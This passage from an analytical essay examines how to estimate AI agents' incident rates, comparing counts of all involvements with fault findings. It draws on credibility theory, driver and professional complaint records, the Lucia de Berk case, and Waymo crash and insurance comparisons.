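A fairly small uncertainty in b is enough to cancel the advantage of counting all involvements. In the example with 40% recognition, after 100,000 tasks the estimate from all involvements has a variance of 0.50 and the estimate from fault findings has a variance of 0.75. If the company's figure for b has a standard error of 0.5, the first variance rises by 0.25 and the two are equal. With more tasks, fault findings would give the better estimate.

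Fault findings have a similar weakness, because the company has to know q to use them. If it believes that investigators recognise 40% of contributions when they actually recognise 50%, it will estimate the agent's rate at 3.75 instead of 3. Both methods rely on a quantity that is hard to observe, and which one is safer depends on whether the company knows more about the background or about its investigators.

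A company that only wants to compare two agents can avoid the problem if the agents do the same work. Both then have the same background rate, which cancels when the company subtracts one involvement rate from the other, leaving the difference in what the agents contribute.

### Riskier work

The background rate does not cancel out when the agents do different work. Suppose the cottage company has two coding agents, and each completes 100,000 tasks. The background rate is 1 involvement per 10,000 tasks for work on test copies of the database and 6 per 10,000 for work on the live database. One agent is careful and adds 1 involvement per 10,000 tasks to either rate, while the other adds 2. The company trusts the careful agent more, so it gives that agent most of the live work.

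| | Test copies | Live database | All tasks | Rate per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 4 in 20,000 | 56 in 80,000 | 60 in 100,000 | 6.0 |
| Other agent | 24 in 80,000 | 16 in 20,000 | 40 in 100,000 | 4.0 |

The careful agent has the lower rate on test copies (2 against 3) and on the live database (7 against 8), but its overall rate is 50% higher than the other agent's. This is entirely because it does a larger share of its work on the live database. If the company subtracted the average background rate of 3.5 from both agents' overall rates, it would conclude that the careful agent contributes 2.5 per 10,000 tasks and the other only 0.5, when the true figures are 1 and 2.

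Credibility weighting does not help here because it corrects for luck, and with 100,000 tasks each, luck explains little of this difference. Collecting more data would make the company more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

Counting only faults would rank the agents correctly if investigators recognised fault equally well in both kinds of work. They may not, because a company will probably investigate the loss of live data more thoroughly than damage to a test copy. If investigators recognised 90% of contributions on the live database and 20% on test copies, the careful agent would average 7.6 findings of fault and the other agent 6.8.

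Researchers who study human accidents have had the same difficulty. *The Bivariate Generalized Waring Distribution and its Application to Accident Theory* (1984) discusses Irwin's model, which splits the variance in accident counts into parts due to chance, proneness and liability (the differing external risks people face). The model cannot separate proneness from liability when there is only one count per person. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* cites a meta-analysis that found more people have repeated injuries than chance would produce, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40. Critics replied that such analyses had not allowed enough for differences in people's underlying risks.

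One remedy is to compare agents within each kind of work, as the middle columns of the table do. If both agents had split their tasks evenly between test copies and the live database, the careful agent would have had an average rate of 4.5 and the other 5.5. This works only if the company has recorded what made the work risky, and an engineer may pass the awkward jobs to the better agent for reasons that nobody logs. Assigning tasks at random would deal with unrecorded differences as well, but it would sometimes give a risky job to the weaker agent.

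### Clustered incidents

All these calculations assume that one incident does not make another more likely, but software incidents often come in groups. The defective database tool might reconnect to the wrong database five times in an afternoon before anyone noticed. The coding agent would then have five involvements from a single cause.

If every cause produced five incidents, the variance of the counts would be five times their mean, and 50 involvements would contain as much information as ten independent ones. In Buhlmann's formula, k would rise from 2 to 10. For the agent with 50 involvements in 100,000 tasks, the weight on its own record would fall from 83% to 50%, and its estimated rate would fall from 4.5 to 3.5.

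A count of incidents must be large to be reliable, and much larger if incidents come in clusters. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, gives a formula for how many claims an insurer needs before it can rely on a group's record alone. For the observed number to fall within 5% of the expected number 95% of the time, the insurer needs about 1,540 expected claims if they follow a Poisson distribution. The requirement grows in proportion to the ratio of variance to mean, so with clusters of five it would be about 7,700. Few companies will have that many AI incidents.

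Clustering can also make equally safe agents look as if they differ in accident proneness. If their incidents come in groups, their counts will be widely spread, like the munitions workers'. Venter points out that in the extreme case, where all individuals share the same non-Poisson distribution, an individual's record should get no weight. A company that attributed all of the extra spread to differences between agents would be giving weight to luck.

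Counting each cause once, no matter how many incidents it produces, would largely solve this. But someone has to decide which incidents share a cause, and that takes some of the investigation that counting involvements was meant to avoid. Grouping incidents is still easier than assigning responsibility, since engineers can often tell that five deletions in one afternoon share a cause without knowing who was responsible.

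### The worst of many agents

Suppose a company runs 100 equally safe agents, each with a true rate of 2 involvements per 10,000 tasks, and looks at their records after 10,000 tasks each. On average, about five agents will have five or more involvements, and there is an 81% chance that at least one will have six or more, at least three times the fleet average. For an agent the company picked beforehand, the chance of six or more would be under 2%. Checking the same agent every day until its record looks bad also makes it more likely that a safe agent will look unsafe by chance.

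Credibility weighting corrects for this if the company correctly models how its agents differ. In the earlier fleet, where agents do differ, six involvements in 10,000 tasks would give an estimate of 3.3, which needs no further correction for the agent being the worst of 100. In a fleet of identical agents, the weight on any agent's record would be zero and the estimate would stay at 2.

For the worst records, however, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed curve. Venter fitted three versions of the model to malpractice claims against 7,744 internists over four years. One used the gamma curve, another a curve with a longer tail, and the third divided the doctors into a good group and a bad group. All three closely matched the overall distribution of claims. But for a doctor with four claims, they predicted 0.87, 1.19 and 0.46 further claims in the next four years. Only two of the doctors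 had four or more claims, so the data gave little evidence of which version was right for such doctors.

A company in this position can set aside the record that drew its attention and start a new count. If the agent with six involvements is no worse than the others, it should have about two in its next 10,000 tasks.

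## What the records of drivers and professionals show

In theory, a company can learn more from counting all involvements than from counting only faults, if investigators miss enough of the real faults. Driving records can be used to test this, because motor vehicle departments keep them for millions of people and often note who was responsible for an accident.

### Blameless accidents in California

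Gebers and Peck (1994), in *An Inventory of California Driver Accident Risk Factors*, used a 1% random sample of the state's licensed drivers. For 152,931 of them, they used accidents in 1986–88 to predict all accidents in 1989–91, regardless of who caused the later ones. They first counted every earlier accident a driver had been in, and then only "responsible" accidents, in which the investigating officer indicated that the driver was at least partly responsible.

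| Accidents in 1986–88 | Drivers with this many accidents of any kind | Their later accidents per driver | Drivers with this many responsible accidents | Their later accidents per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130,178 | 0.138 | 146,342 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 19,848 | 0.213 | 6,247 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 2,537 | 0.306 | 310 | 0.368 |
| 3 or more | 368 | 0.554 | 32 | 0.438 |

The correlation with later accidents was 0.091 for all earlier accidents and 0.051 for those the driver was responsible for, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gebers and Peck concluded that, "contrary to intuition", the total number of accidents is the better predictor.

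In the table, however, drivers with one responsible accident went on to have more accidents than drivers with one accident of any kind, and the same pattern holds for two accidents. The total has the higher correlation mainly because it identifies more drivers. About 15% of drivers had at least one accident, but only 4% had a responsible one, which is too few to account for much of the variation among drivers.

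Combining the two halves of the table tests more directly whether blameless accidents predict future ones. Subtracting the drivers with no accidents from those with no responsible accidents leaves 16,164 drivers who had accidents but whom no officer had marked as responsible. They went on to have about 0.22 accidents each, roughly 60% more than drivers with clean records and not far below the 0.25 of drivers with at least one responsible accident. Having been in an accident therefore affected the forecast much more than an officer's judgement of responsibility did.

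### Forecasts for groups and for individuals

A correlation of 0.091 means that earlier accidents account for less than 1% of the variation in later ones. Even among drivers with three or more accidents in the first period, 63% had none in the second. When Gebers and Peck used six years of records to predict accidents in the next six, the correlation for total accidents rose only to 0.130.

Gebers (1990), in *Traffic Conviction- and Accident-Record Facts*, had already described such correlations as "too low for accurate individual prediction", though good enough to identify groups of drivers with a much higher risk. Gebers's 1999 study of about 140,000 drivers measured both individual and group prediction by comparing 17 statistical models. When a model used only age, sex, licence class and traffic citations, the 1,000 drivers it rated riskiest had 555 accidents in the next four years. Adding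 responsible accidents to the model raised this to 567, and adding all accidents instead raised it to 603, so blameless accidents helped to improve the group forecast.

The models did much worse at picking out individuals. The best model identified about 28% of the drivers who went on to have an accident. Gebers set each model's threshold so that it flagged as many drivers as had accidents, so about 28% of the flagged drivers had one. The published figures imply that about 17% of all drivers had an accident. A licensing agency could reasonably use such a flag to decide who gets a warning letter, but nearly three-quarters of the recipients would have had no accident in the next four years anyway.

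### Mileage as a rival explanation

Blameless accidents could also predict later ones just because some people drive more than others. Someone who drives all day is more likely to be hit in one period and again in the next, however careful they are. Gebers and Peck did not adjust their tables for mileage, and they attributed men's worse records largely to the greater distances men drive.

The gamma-Poisson model suggests how much mileage could explain. In that model, a driver with one accident should later have (a + 1)/a times as many accidents as a driver with none. The observed ratio is 1.54, so a is about 1.85. If all drivers were equally careful and accidents rose in proportion to miles, a standard deviation in mileage of about 74% of the mean would produce the whole effect. That much variation is plausible in a population that includes both retired people and delivery drivers. The model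 also predicts a ratio of 2.1 for drivers with two accidents, close to the observed 2.2. For drivers with three or more, it predicts about 2.7, while the observed ratio was 4.0, but there were only 368 such drivers and some may have driven extremely long distances.

Mileage probably does not explain all of the link between earlier and later accidents. When Gebers and Peck included citations, licence class, age and sex in one model, one earlier accident still raised the odds of a later one by 33%, even though all four factors partly reflect how much people drive. In a review of earlier research in *Bus driver accident record; stability over time, exposure and culpability*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2019) describe the relationship between how much people drive and how many accidents they have as positive but weak and not linear. Still, the California figures cannot separate careless drivers from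 drivers who are often on the road.

### Blameless drivers as a sample of traffic

Some road-safety researchers assume that how often drivers are in crashes that weren't their fault depends only on how much they drive. Quasi-induced exposure relies on this assumption and uses the blameless parties in crashes to estimate who was on the road. The method is useful when nobody has measured how far different groups drive, and researchers have applied it to cars with automated driving features as well as to human drivers.

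Suppose police have records of 1,000 two-car crashes, each with one driver at fault and one blameless. Drivers under 25 make up 300 of the drivers at fault and 150 of the blameless ones. If drivers at fault hit whoever is nearby, the blameless drivers are like a random sample of traffic, so people under 25 do about 15% of the driving. They cause 30% of the crashes, about twice their share of the driving.

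The calculation works only if blameless drivers are a random sample. If careless drivers are also more likely to be hit, perhaps because they brake late or sit in other people's blind spots, they will be overrepresented among the blameless. The method would then overstate how much they drive and so understate how dangerous they are.

This assumption seems to conflict with the California results, in which officially blameless drivers had many more accidents later. If the assumption is right, either mileage explains those results or many of the drivers were not really blameless.

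### Strict and lenient judgements of fault

Traffic psychologists Anders af Wåhlberg and Lisa Dorn proposed a way to test the assumption that blameless crashes are random. If it holds, blameless crashes should be unrelated to at-fault crashes among drivers with equal exposure. Drivers with only blameless crashes should also resemble drivers with no crashes, for instance in experience. In *Culpable versus non-culpable traffic accidents; What is wrong with this picture?* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2007), they compared two samples of bus drivers. The blameless drivers looked as expected in the sample where a harsh criterion put drivers at fault in 70% of accidents, but not in the sample where a lenient criterion put them at fault in only 50%.

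A larger study, Dorn and af Wåhlberg's *Behavioural culpability for traffic accidents* (2018), found the same kind of problem in the 2006–08 records of 2,277 London bus drivers, whose company had judged them at fault in 44% of their crashes. Drivers with more at-fault crashes also tended to have more no-fault crashes (a correlation of 0.262), even though all of them worked full-time and so spent roughly equal hours on the road. Drivers' no-fault crashes in one year correlated with their no-fault crashes in another at 0.204 on average, compared with 0.163 for at-fault crashes. Drivers with only no-fault crashes averaged 8.3 years of experience, close to the 8.2 of drivers with at-fault crashes and below the 9.2 of drivers with no crashes.

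Dorn and af Wåhlberg think the company's judgements were too lenient. A bus company judges fault largely to settle insurance claims, and it has a financial reason not to blame its own drivers. For prediction, it matters instead whether the driver's actions contributed to the crash, and more than one driver can contribute. Based on their two studies, they recommend a criterion under which drivers are culpable in at least 70% of crashes.

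The California results could be consistent with the view that blameless crashes are random if judgements of fault were lenient, so that many drivers who contributed to a crash were not marked responsible. Officers marked the driver as responsible in only about 27% of involvements in the California data, and they may never have investigated some of the rest. The table below is based on the assumptions that drivers contributed to 70 of every 100 involvements and that nobody wrongly blamed a driver.

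| Of every 100 involvements | California drivers | London bus drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Officially at fault | 27 | 44 |
| Officially blameless, but the driver contributed | 43 | 26 |
| Truly blameless | 30 | 30 |
| Share of officially blameless involvements to which the driver contributed | 59% | 46% |

If these figures are right, officially blameless crashes would predict later crashes even if truly blameless ones did not. The 70% figure comes from bus drivers, and the figure for motorists may be lower. If it were 50%, drivers in California would still have contributed to about a third of the crashes for which they were officially blameless.

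There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. Dorn and af Wåhlberg advise researchers to keep adjusting their criterion for fault until the blameless drivers look random. A result reached this way cannot also serve as evidence that blameless crashes are random. They acknowledge that there is no independent way to judge culpability, so a failed test could mean that their theory is wrong rather than that the company misjudged its crashes. They also note that some drivers may regularly work on more dangerous routes, which would make no-fault crashes cluster among the same drivers without any carelessness by the drivers or misjudgement by the company.

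Their study of bus drivers in Uppsala, Sweden, avoids some of these difficulties. The drivers rotated among dozens of routes, so they faced similar risks. Af Wåhlberg judged each crash himself by a strict standard, counting drivers as blameless only if they could not have avoided the crash by behaving differently. About a third of crashes were blameless by that standard. Removing them made drivers' records less consistent over time in eight of ten comparisons, though it should have made the records more consistent if blameless crashes were just noise. In the longest comparison, which covered 133 drivers over two six-year periods, the correlation between periods was 0.408 for all crashes and 0.280 for culpable ones.

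Af Wåhlberg and Dorn attribute this to the smaller number of crashes, since rarer events produce lower correlations even when the underlying tendency is just as stable. They may be right, but the samples were too small to settle it. Still, a company with a short record would lose data in the same way if it discarded every event for which it was blameless. Even an expert's strict judgements of fault did not clearly improve on the total number of crashes.

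It does not matter for a forecast whether repeated blameless crashes come from carelessness, misjudged fault or a dangerous route, but it does matter for punishment, because a dangerous route is not the driver's fault.

### What insurers charge after a blameless accident

Some insurers charge drivers more after accidents that were not their fault. The Consumer Federation of America's *Major Insurance Companies Raise Premiums After Not-At-Fault Accidents* (2017) reports quotes from five large insurers in ten US cities for two hypothetical women. Both were 30, lived at the same address and drove the same model of car 10,000 miles a year. A not-at-fault accident raised the average quote by $78 (6.6%) for the woman with the higher income and $208 (9.6%) for the woman with the lower income. Progressive raised its quotes in all eight cities where state law allowed it, while State Farm never did.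 Claims Journal reports that the average increase in New York City was about $400.

Insurance Journal's *Auto Insurers Dispute Consumer Report on Tactics Used in No-Fault Accidents* (2017) reports the industry's reply. Loretta Worters of the Insurance Information Institute said it is "rarely clear-cut" which driver is at fault, and that a blameless driver's insurer often has expenses too. David Snyder of the Property Casualty Insurers of America objected that the higher-income woman had three years of continuous insurance and the other had none. This is a good objection to the comparison between the two women, but it does not explain why each woman's own premium rose after the accident. None of the industry representatives quoted offered data showing that not-at-fault accidents predict later claims. They could have cited the California research for this, although State Farm's practice suggests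 that an insurer can manage without the surcharge.

Oklahoma and California prohibit insurers from raising premiums because of a collision in which the customer was not at fault. The 2026 text of Oklahoma's statute, *Certain cancellation, refusal to renew or increase of premium rate*, also bars insurers from cancelling a policy or refusing to renew it for that reason. Oklahoma first passed this law in 1980.

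The California Code of Regulations' *Determination of "Principally at-Fault" Accidents* (text current to September 2024) allows an insurer to hold an accident against a driver only if the driver's conduct was at least 51% of its legal cause and the accident caused an injury, a death or more than $1,000 of damage. A driver who was 40% responsible therefore counts as blameless, as do both drivers when they share the responsibility equally. The insurer must investigate for itself and cannot rely on a public agency's finding of responsibility in the driver's record. California insurers therefore have to ignore many of the accidents that the state's researchers found useful for prediction.

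Other states had similar rules long before the 2017 dispute. In a report to the governor and legislature, the Virginia Bureau of Insurance (1989) listed ten states, including Virginia, whose laws prevented insurers from assigning points to drivers who were not at fault. According to the report, insurers could get around such laws by declining to renew a blameless driver's policy in their cheapest programme and offering a more expensive one instead, a practice that Virginia had only recently begun to restrict. Customers who complained to the bureau about surcharges got them removed in about a third of cases. The error rate among all surcharges was probably lower, since customers chose whether to complain, but insurers evidently made many mistakes when deciding who was at fault.

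Legislators and regulators are still divided over these surcharges. *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2024), a bill before the Maryland General Assembly, would have allowed drivers up to two not-at-fault claims in three years without paying more. It failed to leave committee, according to *Bill Prohibiting Premium Increases for Non-Fault Accidents Fails to Report from Committee*, a notice from NAMIC, an insurers' trade association. In November 2026 Missouri proposed banning not-at-fault surcharges and requiring insurers to justify all their rates actuarially by 2028, as Romero (2026) reported in *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*. Those two requirements could conflict, because a surcharge may be actuarially justified even when the driver did nothing wrong.

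### Complaints against police officers and doctors

Police forces and medical regulators have a similar problem with complaints, most of which never lead to a finding against anyone. A complaint might be false, or true but impossible to prove, and a single complaint is often one person's word against another's.

Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, studied about 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers, of which investigators upheld only a small share. Officers with more allegations later cost the city more in civil rights lawsuits, and the relationship was strong, especially among officers with the most allegations. The 1% of officers with the worst allegation records generated almost five times as many payouts as an average officer, and more than four times as much in total damages.

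Lawsuits are a better test than further complaints would be, because they involve a separate process and usually more serious harm. They are still an imperfect measure of misconduct, because cities settle many cases without admitting fault. An officer who makes many arrests also has more occasions for both allegations and lawsuits than one who works at a desk. The study supports using unproven allegations to decide which officers to look at more closely, but it cannot establish that any one allegation is true.

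*Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark and colleagues, 2013) found a similar concentration among Australian doctors. The study covered almost 19,000 formal complaints that patients had made to state and territory health commissions over about a decade. Around 3% of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter. Doctors with more past complaints tended to receive another sooner. A doctor's estimated risk of a further complaint within two years ranged from under 10% to over 80%.

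Those forecasts are much sharper than California's forecasts for drivers, perhaps because a few doctors collect so many complaints. But Bismark and colleagues predicted complaints, not injuries. A brusque surgeon with excellent results might attract more complaints than a charming one with poor results. Doctors who treat more patients or do riskier operations also have more opportunities to receive complaints. A regulator could use a doctor's complaint count to decide whether to offer early help or review the doctor's work, but would need other evidence before restricting the doctor's licence.

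### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a Dutch nurse who went to prison partly because she had been present at so many incidents. After a baby died at a children's hospital in The Hague in September 2001, colleagues noticed how often she had been on duty when patients died or needed resuscitation. Investigators then reviewed her shifts there and at another hospital. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. An appeal court upheld the sentence in 2004 and raised the number of murders to seven.

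At the first trial, a statistician calculated the probability that a nurse would be present at so many incidents by chance. The answer was 1 in 342 million. It came from these figures:

| Ward | All shifts | De Berk's shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Second hospital, first ward | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Second hospital, second ward | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |
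| Total | 1,734 | 201 | 27 | 14 |

The statistician assumed that incidents fell on shifts at random and calculated a probability for each ward. For the children's hospital, the chance that all eight incidents would fall in de Berk's 142 shifts was about 1 in 9 million. The statistician multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses there, because suspicion might have fallen on any of them, and got about 1 in 335,000. The figures for the other two wards were about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14, and multiplying all three together gave 1 in 342 million.

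That last multiplication was a mistake. Each figure is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and multiplying enough such figures makes almost anyone look suspicious. A nurse who worked on 20 wards and had an ordinary result of 1 in 2 on each would get about 1 in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, gives about 1 in 1.6 million for the three original figures.

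A more serious problem was the assumption that all nurses had the same chance of an incident on every shift. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2018), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, recalculated the probability while allowing nurses to differ for innocent reasons. One nurse might work more nights, care for sicker patients or call a doctor sooner when a patient looks unwell. They used a gamma-Poisson model in which the standard deviation of nurses' rates equals the average rate. At the average rate, a nurse would have about 3.1 incidents in 201 shifts. The model gives the probability of 14 or more as (3.1/4.1) to the 14th power, or about 1 in 49 with the unrounded average. If every nurse had the same rate, the Poisson distribution would give about 1 in 180,000.

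Gill and colleagues assumed this spread between nurses rather than measuring it, so 1 in 49 is also uncertain. But their result shows how much the original figure depended on an unchecked assumption. In a country with many thousands of nurses, a record with a probability of 1 in 49 would be common.

The counts were also unreliable. Investigators already suspected de Berk when they decided which events were suspicious, and they searched her shifts more thoroughly than other people's. The philosopher of science Ton Derksen, who campaigned for her release with his sister, the doctor Metta de Noo, found that her presence had influenced which events counted as incidents. The children's ward had six deaths in the three years when she worked there and seven in the three years before.

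Even a correct calculation would not have given the probability that de Berk was innocent. The very small chance of coincidence has to be weighed against the chance that a nurse would murder her patients, which is also extremely small. The appeal court said it had not relied on the calculation, and it put more weight on medical evidence of poisoning. But it treated her repeated presence at the events as part of the case against her. Judges reopened the case in 2008 after experts cast doubt on the medical evidence, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

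In 2022 the Royal Statistical Society published guidance for investigations of this kind, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* It warns that a cluster of deaths can have many causes besides misconduct, and that investigators who already have a suspect tend to interpret ambiguous events as further evidence. It recommends that the people who decide which events are suspicious should not know who was on duty, and that they should apply the same criteria to every shift, including those the suspect did not work. A company that counts its agents' involvements could likewise hide the agents' names from whoever decides what counts as an incident.

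## Crash data from driverless cars

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the most complete records comparable to those kept on human drivers, police officers and doctors. US companies must report the cars' crashes to the federal government. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, also publishes its mileage, and an insurer has compared Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers. Researchers can therefore study involvement, exposure and something close to fault in the same system.

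### What companies must report

NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026 and include carmakers, equipment suppliers and operators of driverless fleets. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For cars that can do all the driving themselves, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which any vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these cars monthly.

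Under the order's 30-second rule, automation counts as active if it was on, or if an attempt to switch it on failed, in the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, explains that the 30 seconds allow for the handover between car and driver and for confusion about which of them is driving. The rule therefore includes some crashes that happened under manual control.

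Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. Now a minor crash needs a report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck another vehicle or object. Suppose a driverless car stops in traffic for no good reason and a van bumps into it, causing $600 of damage. The company no longer has to report this, though it would have to if the car had bumped into the van instead.

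NHTSA made the change to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car, because it had found reports of minor damage less likely to help its investigations. It concedes that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, and it still collects reports of more serious crashes of this kind. But whether a minor crash is counted now depends on which vehicle hit the other. A fleet's reported crashes may also have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in its driving.

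The order does not require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA has declined to add that requirement. The agency describes the order as a way to find defects early, not to compare technologies. Without required mileage reports, the public can count every company's crashes but can calculate a crash rate only for a company that volunteers its mileage.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

Waymo's mileage made a comparison with human drivers possible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started from all the reports companies filed about highly automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024.

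| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation active | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The fourth stage keeps 22% of the 736 crashes. It is necessary because people don't call the police about every scratch, while companies had to report almost all of them. The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. If two of them agreed, they accepted that answer. They discussed the remaining cases.

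Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways. Waymo's involvement rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

This figure depends heavily on the fourth stage. The 64 crashes include 39 that the researchers marked as "maybe", and without those Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human one. If the researchers had kept all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate of police-reported crashes. That comparison would be unfair, but anyone who divided the federal crash reports by Waymo's mileage would get a similar result.

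The results also varied by city.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result is based on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% higher. (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release about the study, gives the Austin difference as 4%, apparently because of rounding.) In San Francisco, the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the city itself. If the city's streets are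 riskier than the rest of the area, the comparison makes Waymo look worse than it should.

Different mixes of work can distort a comparison, as they did for the cottage company's two coding agents. The mix of cities makes little difference to Waymo's comparison with human drivers. If human drivers had divided 50 million miles among the four cities as Waymo did, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer. The mix of streets within each city could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so it is unclear how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

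### Crashes the car caused and crashes it met

Teoh and colleagues also judged whether the automated car was the main contributor to each crash. For Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, they answered "yes" for five and "maybe" for five. They did not make the same judgement about human drivers, but a rough estimate is possible. Waymo notes that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If each crash has one main contributor, human drivers are the main contributor in about 56% of the crashes they are involved in.

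| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This driver or car was the main contributor | 2.26 | 0.20 | 91% lower |
| Someone else was the main contributor | 1.80 | 1.08 | 40% lower |
| All involvements | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% lower |

On these assumptions, the involvement rate understates how much better Waymo's cars are than human drivers at not causing crashes, because other people mainly cause most of the crashes Waymo's cars have. But Waymo's cars are also involved less often than human drivers in crashes that other people mainly cause. They may be good at avoiding other people's mistakes, which Koopman regards as part of being safe, or they may spend more time on streets where people make fewer mistakes.

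Rear-end crashes show a similar pattern, and comparing them doesn't require judging who contributed. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

A car that is hit may still have contributed to the crash. Across all companies, the study covered 53 rear-end crashes that a person might have reported. The automated car was the striking vehicle in three of them, but the researchers judged it the main or possible main contributor in seven. So in at least four crashes, they thought the automated car might be the main contributor even though it had not struck the other vehicle.

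### Waymo's own figures

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers regardless of fault. For more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. Its figures for 271 million miles through June 2026 are almost the same. By then its cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so the early result there was probably bad luck.

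Waymo defines involvement more narrowly than NHTSA does. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car allegedly contributed, and crashes in which the car was parked in a proper space. It does so because police records for human drivers also leave out such vehicles. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits any Waymo car that caused two others to collide by braking or swerving.

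For injury crashes, Waymo's 82% is very close to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found in their IIHS study. The two analyses differ much more on the human crash rate. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes, which raises the rate by about half, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than that of human drivers by its own benchmark and about 76% lower in the IIHS study.

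Estimates of the human crash rate differ by a factor of five, and the conclusion holds across them only because the difference between Waymo and human drivers is so large. A company trying to show that one agent is 20% safer than another would need a much better estimate of the background rate.

Injury figures also overstate how well driverless cars drive, because often nobody is inside to be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty when they crashed. Having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving.

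### Insurance claims

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. When a driver is responsible for damage or injury to someone else, the driver's liability insurance pays for it. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compares Waymo's liability claims with those of human drivers insured through Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. The researchers, who work for Swiss Re and Waymo, counted a claim if the insurer had paid it or was likely to, and took payment as a sign that the driver was at least partly responsible. They point out that this differs from legal fault, because a claims adjuster rather than a court assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility.

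In 3.9 million driverless miles, Waymo had three property damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. It had no injury claims, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. These numbers are small, but a later study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims over that distance. Those rates were 88% and 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and the reductions were nearly as large when compared with people driving the newest cars.

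Waymo's cars therefore do much better than human drivers on both involvement and liability, though the difference is larger for liability. This is to be expected if liability mostly leaves out the crashes that other people cause. The reduction in claims is also close to the 91% in the rough estimate of crashes to which Waymo's cars were the main contributor.

The gap may have other explanations. A driverless car films its own crashes, so an adjuster may clear it when a human driver would have no evidence to offer. The insurance benchmark is also different because it covers drivers who live where Waymo operates, wherever they crashed, and includes motorway driving. Swiss Re had to estimate how far those drivers drove. Both comparisons also rely on Waymo for its own mileage, so they could agree even if that figure were wrong.

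The two measures could differ more for a system that improves less on human drivers. Suppose a car caused half as many crashes as human drivers but was involved in just as many crashes caused by others. With the split in the table above, its liability would be 50% lower than that of human drivers, but its involvement rate would be only 28% lower. A company that looked only at involvement could overlook much of the improvement.

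### Rear-end crashes and abrupt braking

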